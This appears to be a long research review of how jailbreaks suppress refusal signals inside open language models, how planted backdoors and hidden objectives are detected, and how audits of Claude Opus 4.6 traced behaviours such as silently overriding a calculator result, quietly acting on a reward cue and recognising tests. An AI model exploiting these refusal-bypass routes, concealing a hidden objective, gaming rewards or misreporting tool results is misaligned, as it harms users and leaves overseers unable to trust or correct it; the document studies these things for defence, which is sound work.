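Ball and colleagues next subtracted each jailbreak vector from the activations while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. On average, 0 to 14% still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57 to 71% still succeeded. When they added the jailbreak vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests, the models complied 27 to 93% of the time, compared with 0 to 19% for a random vector.

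The part shared by these seemingly unrelated attacks therefore affects behaviour, but this doesn't show that the attacks all work the same way. If every attack ends by weakening refusal, each jailbreak vector will point partly against the refusal direction, and subtracting that vector will strengthen refusal whatever the earlier steps were.

Ball and colleagues also tested a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks work by weakening a signal for harmful content. Most jailbreaks did weaken the signal, but those that weakened it most were not the most successful. In Qwen, an attack that gave the model an evil persona succeeded 97% of the time, although it reduced the signal by a fairly small amount.

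### Jailbreaks that work on more than one model

Transfer of jailbreaks between models is sometimes taken as further evidence for a common mechanism. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models, and a judge model scored how harmful and helpful each response was. A prompt's strength against a model was its average score over the ten responses, and the prompt counted as successful if any response scored at least 0.5.

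The measure of how similarly two models represent text is based on 10,000 harmless instructions. In each model, every instruction is paired with the 100 others whose activations are closest to its own. The similarity score is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Because the measure doesn't use harmful prompts, the models' refusals can't directly affect it.

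The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some pairs of dissimilar models also showed strong transfer, but no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, using three pairs of models from different families. They also trained each imitator on some of its own refusals so that it would keep refusing plainly harmful requests. The training made the models more similar, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although imitation training may also change other things.

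The result suggests that many jailbreaks exploit something models learn along with their ordinary abilities. However, it compares models, so it doesn't show whether different attacks exploit the same weakness. All 33 strategies could transfer between two models that shared 33 separate weaknesses, one for each strategy. Similarly, in the superposition experiments, models with similar internal geometry shared many attacks that had no single common cause.

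### Probes that fail on new attacks

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for several mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the 300 unaltered requests. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median method succeeded between 2 and 26% of the time, depending on the model.

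Linear probes and small neural networks were trained to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

To test the probes on new methods, Kirch and colleagues trained them on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes were more accurate on omitted attacks. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

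A probe could also fail in this way if it had learned to recognise the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the training set contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects which method wrote the prompt can predict success with 90% accuracy without any information about why the attacks work. It would have no useful basis for predictions about a third method, and it would do worse than chance if that method resembled the weaker of the first two but usually succeeded. The same failures could therefore occur even if all three methods acted on the same part of the model.

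Kirch and colleagues partly answered this objection by using the probes to change the models' activations. They either moved the activations along a linear probe's weights or adjusted them step by step until a neural network probe predicted success or failure more strongly. They did this in the middle layer at every position, and chose settings that preserved the models' scores on general knowledge questions.

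They tested the changes on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Pushing the activations towards "success" nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them the other way made the models refuse more often. The neural network probes were more effective than the linear ones. If the probes had learned only to recognise attack methods, we would have little reason to expect these effects.

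The interventions are good evidence that the probes found something that influences compliance. They are much weaker evidence that each attack type has its own mechanism, because the probes used in the main interventions were trained on many attack types together. A more direct test would train a probe on one type, use it to strengthen refusal, and check whether this stopped only attacks of that type. Ball and colleagues did something similar with their vectors, and the effect carried over to other types. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

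### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it has no strong signal that the request is harmful, or because that signal doesn't lead to refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction slightly later, at the markers that come before the reply. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harmfulness. In the jailbroken prompts they studied, the harmfulness signal often remained even though the model did not refuse.

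Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these two directions to compare three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how strongly successful jailbreaks activated each direction in a late layer before the reply began:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present |
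| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns. These differences between attacks support the view that attacks take different routes, and they are much more specific evidence than a probe's failure to generalise. The rewording attack succeeded while the refusal signal was active, so a strong refusal signal at this point doesn't guarantee a refusal.

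The choice of layer also affects whether harmfulness and refusal look like one mechanism or two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and very different in the late layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could easily have treated them as a single signal.

Chua and colleagues next measured activations over the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply. Both signals became strong for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately active for the code attack. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it. By then, however, the model was also processing harmful text, so the signals may only reflect that text.

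To connect the signals, they trained the models to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. For a harmful prompt, part of the training penalty was

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure the strength of the two signals and m is the level each should reach. A similar penalty applied during the reply. Average success across four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen.

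This suggests that one repair can weaken attacks that work in different ways. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the fall in attack success does not show how much the link between the signals contributed.

### Signals that persist under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind these signals in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They needed pairs in which the model refused a plain request but answered the jailbroken version. Of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 on Llama-3 and 378 on Llama-2 produced such a pair.

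They traced the refusal direction back through the network to estimate how much each attention head contributed to it, then compared the heads' outputs on harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts. In Llama-3, 21 of the 416 heads they examined responded to harmful prompts but much more weakly to jailbroken ones. Most of these were in the first few layers. Another 17, mainly in the middle layers, responded even more strongly to the jailbroken prompts. Llama-2 had 20 heads of the first kind and 19 of the second.

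The words of the original request affected both groups similarly. The text that the jailbreak added weakened the first group and strengthened the second. This helps explain how an attack can prevent refusal while leaving other signs of harmful content in place.

Yin and colleagues then imitated the attack by pushing the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Both models had refused almost all of these requests before the intervention:

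| Heads changed | Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads (21 or 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Same number of random heads (21 or 20) | 4.0% | 10.2% |

This shows that weakening a few heads is enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour, but not that real attacks depend on those heads, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that they do. Many randomly chosen heads have little to do with refusal, so they are a weak control. In Llama-3, another 80 heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests but stayed much the same under attack. Changing some of those would test whether the suppressed heads have a special role or any group of refusal-related heads would have the same effect.

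The signals that persist are weaker than "robust" might suggest. Across the middle layers, attacks reduced the average strength of the heads' contributions by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3, compared with plain harmful requests. Disabling the heads that had become stronger under attack lowered this average by another 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so other components must supply much of what remains.

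What remains can still help detect attacks. Yin and colleagues built a detector that needs no training by combining activations that separate harmful from harmless requests. On one set of attacks, it scored 0.976 with Gemma-2B's activations, where 1 means no mistakes, compared with 0.270 when they used the model's own refusals as the detector. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement on the same set was only from 0.581 to 0.649.

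Yin and colleagues pooled several kinds of attack when they classified the heads, so their categories describe an average across those attacks. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) separates the attacks and reports that different jailbreaks of Llama-2 weaken or bypass different safety-related heads. A small set of heads could therefore matter for jailbreaks in general even if no single head matters for all of them.

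### Refusal and agreement in the late layers

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and looked for components that directly favour words of refusal, such as "Sorry", or of agreement, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and another in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active they were under attack, with 1 meaning the refusal head's usual level on harmful requests or the agreement head's on harmless ones:

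| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewording by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rewording inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Request hidden in code | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Evolutionary search, first method | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Evolutionary search, second method | 0.07 | 0.28 |

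He and colleagues write that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but their figures for this model vary by attack. The suffix and rewording attacks left the refusal head fully active, and the two evolutionary searches barely affected the agreement head.

The table also shows that attacks that look very different can have almost the same effect on these two heads. The rows for the nonsense suffix and the fluent rewording are identical to two decimal places, while the two evolutionary searches differ much more from each other despite using similar methods. The match between suffix and rewording depends on the model. In Vicuna-13B, the suffix attack gave 0.99 for agreement and 0.73 for refusal, while rewording gave 0.34 and 0.99.

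Timing may explain how an attack can succeed with the refusal head active. In some successful jailbreaks, the model first refused and then answered. In one such reply that He and colleagues tracked, the refusal head was active at first and weakened as the reply continued. Measurements taken before the first word would miss this change.

He et al. also trained probes to separate safe from harmful prompts. Across the five models, the probability a probe assigned to "safe" correlated with the combined shift in the refusal and agreement heads at 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation is likely because the heads help produce the activations that later layers use. They did not test whether changing the heads would stop the jailbreaks from working.

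### One attack traced to particular heads

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied one simple attack, which changes the grammatical tense of a request. They compared cases in which the change turned a refusal into an answer with cases in which the model refused both versions. They then estimated which connections inside the network mattered in each case and selected attention heads that appeared among these connections only when the attack worked.

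Disabling these heads reduced the attack's success rate in all four models:

| Model | Before | Heads disabled | After full training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 9% |

Disabling random heads lowered success by only about 1 to 2 points. The selected heads therefore contribute to this attack, but disabling them removed only about a tenth to a third of its successes, so most of its effect remains unexplained. Probes on some of the heads in Llama distinguished the two tenses with up to 77% accuracy, which links the tense of the prompt to those heads.

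The full method first learns adjustments to the strength of the heads' outputs, then trains the whole model to refuse with those adjustments in place, and finally removes them. The resulting models resisted the attack much better but also refused many more harmless requests. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 29% to 67% and Qwen's from 13% to 71%. Some of the added resistance may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

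The same problem makes it hard to interpret the effect on other attacks. After training against the change of tense, Llama's failure rate fell from 15% to 1% on optimised suffixes and from 30% to 15% on another kind of jailbreak. If the attacks share a mechanism, repairing it would explain both drops. But a model that refuses more often in general would also resist more attacks, even if each attack worked differently.

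In 2026, researchers studying another kind of system, safety classifiers, found that independently optimised attacks converged on a small set of neurons, and that the meanings of those neurons predicted new failures.

### Whether the studies disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from where and how researchers looked. In Llama-2-7B, Yin et al. searched only layers 0 to 14 and found suppressed heads mostly in the early layers. He et al. searched every layer and found their two main heads in layers 21 and 26, but they looked for direct effects on the model's choice of words, so they would miss an early head that acted through later heads. Both groups could have found parts of the same process.

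Researchers also use "harmfulness" for different signals. In *JailbreakScope*, He and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt, and the probes' directions corresponded partly to words such as "Sorry" and "cannot". In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a refusal signal. That would explain why the probes still rated the rewording attack harmful in the late layers of Llama-2-7B, while *HARC* reports that a similar attack suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active. Ball and colleagues also measured harmfulness at the end of the prompt. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, jailbreaks reduced the signal less in three of their four models.

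The conflict between Ball's and Kirch's findings is harder to explain by location alone. Steering can work across attacks that share only part of their effect, while a probe may rely on the part they don't share. The choice of models may also matter. The models in Ball's study were easy to jailbreak with most of the attacks she and her colleagues selected. In Kirch's study, the probes carried over to other attacks best in the Mistral model, which was also the easiest to jailbreak. Attacks that defeat stronger safety training might need more varied mechanisms, but neither study tested this.

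The experimental findings may also conflict. Arditi et al. found that an optimised suffix nearly eliminated the refusal signal in a small Qwen model, while He et al. found the main refusal head fully active under this kind of attack in Llama-2-7B. The results could both be right, because the models differ and one head is only part of a signal. Measuring the whole refusal direction and the individual head in one model, with the same suffixes, would show whether they conflict.

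The evidence so far favours a partly shared mechanism. Many jailbreaks affect signals that help produce refusal, but they seem to reach those signals by different routes. Some succeed while a refusal signal is still active. Almost all the evidence comes from open models released in 2023 and 2024, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may differ.

A better test would undo several kinds of attack in one model. For each successful jailbreak, researchers could use activation patching to replace the early heads' outputs with those from the plain request, then check whether the model refuses again. They could repeat this with the late heads, using random heads and other refusal-related heads as controls. If restoring the same early heads stopped persona, code and suffix attacks, those attacks would share an early mechanism as well as a final effect. If stopping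 each attack required restoring different early heads, but restoring the same late heads stopped them all, the attacks would follow separate routes until late in the network.

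## Tests with planted causes, and developers' audits

Nobody knows the true cause of most jailbreaks and odd behaviours, so a convincing explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cause, for example by adding training examples in which a harmful reply always follows an unusual phrase. The model then behaves normally until the phrase, or trigger, appears. This hidden rule is called a backdoor or trojan. A second team that doesn't know the trigger attacks the model and tries to identify the trigger, and anyone can compare the team's answer with the real one.

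Planting a known cause in a model is the most direct way to measure the reliability of explanations based on attacks, but it covers only the planted cause. A trojaned model also has the weaknesses of an ordinary model, so an attack that misses the trigger may have found another, equally real weakness.

### Triggers that work but that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was a contest of this kind for language models. Participants received trojaned models and the harmful target texts that the triggers produced, and had to find the triggers. The contest used two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when given a recovered trigger. Recall measures how closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones. Both scores count short runs of words that two texts share, and a perfect match scores 1.

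Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives these results for Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Attack success | Match with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Not given | 0.14 |
| PEZ, a standard search | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA, a standard search | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Universal trigger search | 0.030 | 0.131 |
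| Best run | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The best run used GCG, a search method that also produces optimised jailbreak suffixes. The triggers it found produced the target texts almost perfectly, but they scored only 0.167 for matching the planted triggers, where 1 is a perfect match. Random sentences scored 0.14 because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. The best run therefore covered only about 3% of the distance from the random score to a perfect one, since (0.167 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.03.

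This can happen because there are so many possible inputs. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10⁴⁰ of them produced a given text, ten million strings would still work. A search that accepts any working string will almost certainly return one that nobody planted. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time while providing almost no information about the planted cause. The participants also knew which outputs to look for, which made it easier to find a working input but didn't help them tell the planted one from the rest.

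Researchers had already met this problem in image classifiers. To recover a trigger, a program searches for a mask M, which sets the trigger's shape and position, and a pattern Δ, which sets its colours. The trigger changes an image x to

(1 − M) · x + M · Δ,

and the search looks for the M and Δ that best make the classifier choose a given class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, pointed out that this search always returns something, even from a clean classifier. In a trojaned one, it may return the planted trigger, a trigger for another class, or a trigger for the right class that barely overlaps with the planted one. They narrowed the search with extra penalties, partly based on rules of thumb, and considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image. Such assumptions help if the planted trigger fits them.

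Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, examined how varied the unplanted triggers are. They trained ten small traffic-sign classifiers, each with its own planted trigger, a patch of 2 by 2 coloured pixels. They then searched each classifier for triggers 50 times from different starting points. The patches they found were all equally effective, but only some resembled the planted one. The patches for each classifier usually fell into four to six clusters. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that training forces the network to learn something that patched images and real images of the target class have in common, and that this also makes other patches work.

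The recovered patch closest to the planted one differed from it by 0.17 on average, with colours scaled from 0 to 1. Some of this resemblance comes from choosing the best of 50, since the closest of 50 patches with random colours would typically differ by about 0.24. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which of several equally effective patches was closest to it.

The search was much better at showing that a trojan existed. Its patches made trojaned classifiers, but not clean ones, assign nearly every image to one class. On each of two datasets, this difference separated 50 trojaned classifiers from 50 clean ones without a mistake.

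### What trojan detectors find

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that started in 2020, tested detectors on a much wider range of models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), scores a detector by the chance that it ranks a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. Methods that search for triggers often scored above 0.9, and two teams scored 1.00 on a set of language models with about 7 billion parameters.

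One of those perfect scores came from BAIT, which searches for the planted reply rather than the trigger. Training a trojan into a model teaches it that each token of the planted reply follows from the one before. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply, after a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues the same way each time with high confidence. If it does, BAIT has found the planted reply. An auditor now knows that the model has a trojan and what it produces, but still has to find out what triggers it.

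Detection also became less reliable when the trojans were weaker. The official test included only language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors all had perfect scores on it. When the researchers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker trojans usually lowered the score by less than 0.05, so the effect depends on the models and detectors.

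Recovered triggers can be useful even if they are not exact. One team retrained text classifiers with them and cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. A developer who only wants to remove a trojan may not need the exact phrase, although Reese and colleagues warn that no current method guarantees complete removal.

Another TrojAI method, FEUD, tried to make recovered triggers readable. It searched for an image patch that produced the target class, then used one model to describe the patch in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. In a 2024 competition, about 100 people used the results to choose the planted trigger from eight options. They were right 92% of the time for a clownfish and 85% for a fork, but only 5% for wood grain and 3% for an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. FEUD had described the wood grain as birds on a tree branch, and redrawing a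 patch as a natural picture can make an error like this look as clear as a correct result.

Researchers in the programme also looked for a trojan in a model's internal features. The trigger was the word "playfully", which the model would output whenever the word appeared in the text. They trained sparse autoencoders on this model and on a clean one, then compared the features active in texts with the trigger, texts with the harmless word "talkative", and texts with neither. If a feature represented the trojan, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. In several layers it seemed to, but harmless texts showed the same difference, so without the "talkative" control the researchers could easily have reported a trojan feature.

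Ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses. If most photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to use grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector may report this as a trojan. The programme counted such reports as false alarms because nobody had planted the rule, but they would be correct results for someone who reads attacks to find a model's heuristics.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a cause broader than a trigger in a model and ask auditors to find it. One model learned from invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.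 *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the original game, in which three of four human teams discovered this objective.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced the human teams with three kinds of AI agent, each evaluated on a different task. A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with models that had planted behaviours and found 7 of the 10 behaviours, although people still had to read through many suspicious transcripts. A second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and 88% of its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it.

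The third agent investigated the model with the hidden objective, using conversations, training data and internal features. It found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often became fixed on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used this test to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on new models.

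The 7 of 10 and the 42% come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how much harder it is to find causes than behaviours. The red-teaming agent could succeed by noticing an odd habit. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that an auditor in the hidden-objective game wins only by finding the single motivation behind dozens of habits. A cluster of replies about chocolate would be a clue to that motivation, but it could equally come from recipes in the training data.

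Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested natural-language autoencoders on the same game. Each autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

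‖h − rebuilt h‖²,

which favours descriptions that carry information about the activation. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. But a description can help to rebuild an activation without being true, and many contained false details about the text the model was reading.

Agents with natural-language autoencoders could find the hidden objective even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. The tool also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders helped in neither case. Natural-language autoencoders mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

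The source of that connection is less certain. The part that writes descriptions started as a copy of the trained model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. When it received an activation about chocolate, it might have supplied the link to reward models from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a general risk that the tool could infer things the activation doesn't contain. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

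The autoencoder gave no advantage to agents that could search only the first stage of training data. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which spent most of their effort on later stages.

### Whether planted causes are too easy to read

Researchers usually plant a cause by briefly training the model on a narrow task. This may leave a stronger trace than ordinary training, where many different examples contribute to a habit. If so, tools will perform better in these tests than in practice.

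TrojAI provides some evidence that the same tool can look nearly perfect or only fairly good depending on how a test's builders plant the trojan. Reese and colleagues trained probes to detect when a trojan was active in 40 language models. When the planted reply had always come immediately after the trigger in training, the probes' average score was 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. The probes' scores were much more closely related to this choice than to the trigger's length or the amount of training.

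One way to find the cause of a new behaviour is to compare a model's features before and after the training that produced it. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) expect this to work less well after broader training, because many features will change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

But planted causes aren't always easy to find, and the difficulty depends on both the cause and the tool. Sparse autoencoders did not reveal the "playfully" trojan, and they did not help in the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put a planted trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

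Similar tools, including natural-language autoencoders, did not help in the counterfactual tests described earlier, where nobody had planted the behaviours, and this is the clearest reason for caution. Success in an auditing game shows that a tool can find the kind of cause researchers plant. That is a reason to try the tool on a real model, but it gives little idea of how often the tool will be right.

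### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6

When developers audit a model before release, they have no list of correct answers, so they need to check an explanation by a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several such cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have been the cause, because descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it and rarely named any other foreign language.

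This pattern made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to guess the user's "real" language from small cues. The researchers then found such examples. This is good evidence because the data could easily have contained none. Retraining the model without those examples would show how much of the behaviour they caused.

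In another case, an automated search for bad behaviour found that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer later. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

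They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the sum, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the calculator's 92. The two methods give the same result for the early calculation, but both use the same model's activations and could share some errors. The graph is evidence that the model used its own answer, but it is much weaker evidence about deception.

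For a third behaviour, the researchers changed the model's activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the autoencoder's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one position. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is better evidence that the model used information about the reward, but small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

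The same tool may help auditors judge whether a model has recognised a test, which could change how it responds to a red-teamer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 positions in each transcript and marked the transcript if any description clearly referred to an evaluation. They marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never said it was being tested. They also marked 2 of 50 sampled ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried them. The rates are useful for comparing scenarios but not for estimating how often the model recognises a test, because examining more positions would raise them.

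### Choosing and checking features

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, developed a way to choose features that may have caused a particular reply. A feature that is more active during bad behaviour may have no effect on it, so their method also considers how the feature affects the output. For a feature with direction d, they calculate

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's error on the reply. The result estimates how much less likely the reply would become if the feature returned to its average level. For example, suppose one feature is 10 units above its average and has a gradient of 0, while another is 2 units above its average and has a gradient of −0.5. The first scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the less active feature is the better candidate.

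To focus on the bad behaviour, they subtracted the score for a good reply to the same prompt. They tried this on two models. One had learned to give wrong health advice and then behaved badly in unrelated ways, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they took the 100 highest-scoring features and strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote new replies. This changed the behaviour for more of these features than for the 100 features whose activity differed most between the bad model and a good one.

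The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it increased general bad behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. The feature, which they call "provocative", was most active in heated political writing, and strengthening it made the model's replies aggressive and extreme.

This could mean that the two behaviours share a cause. But a feature that makes any text more extreme would probably increase many kinds of bad behaviour, including some that normally arise in other ways. Strengthening a feature only shows what it can do, so weakening it in the model that already behaves badly gives better evidence of whether it caused that behaviour. For this feature, the figures published in the text cover only strengthening.

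Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that a convincing feature can fail such checks. They had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another. The correct completion was the recipient's name, and the model gave it 79.7% of the time. The feature most strongly linked to mistakes was labelled "cryptographic keys", and it was active almost only when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys and on 19 of the other 255.

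Removing the "cryptographic keys" feature lowered accuracy on those 45 sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, a change of one sentence. If the feature had caused the mistakes by making the model confuse door keys with encryption keys, removing it should have raised accuracy. The researchers then generated new sets of sentences from four other random starting points. The model still failed on at least 75% of the sentences with keys in every set, but the feature came first in only one of the five runs.

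The top feature changed between runs partly because several features had almost equally strong links to failure. The three that came first in the other runs had ranked second, third and fifth in the original one. Naming the whole group would have given a more stable result than naming only the top feature, but it still wouldn't have shown that the group caused the mistakes. The features could all be responding to the word "keys" while the error arose elsewhere. Removing them together, or intervening in an earlier layer, would test whether they caused the mistakes.
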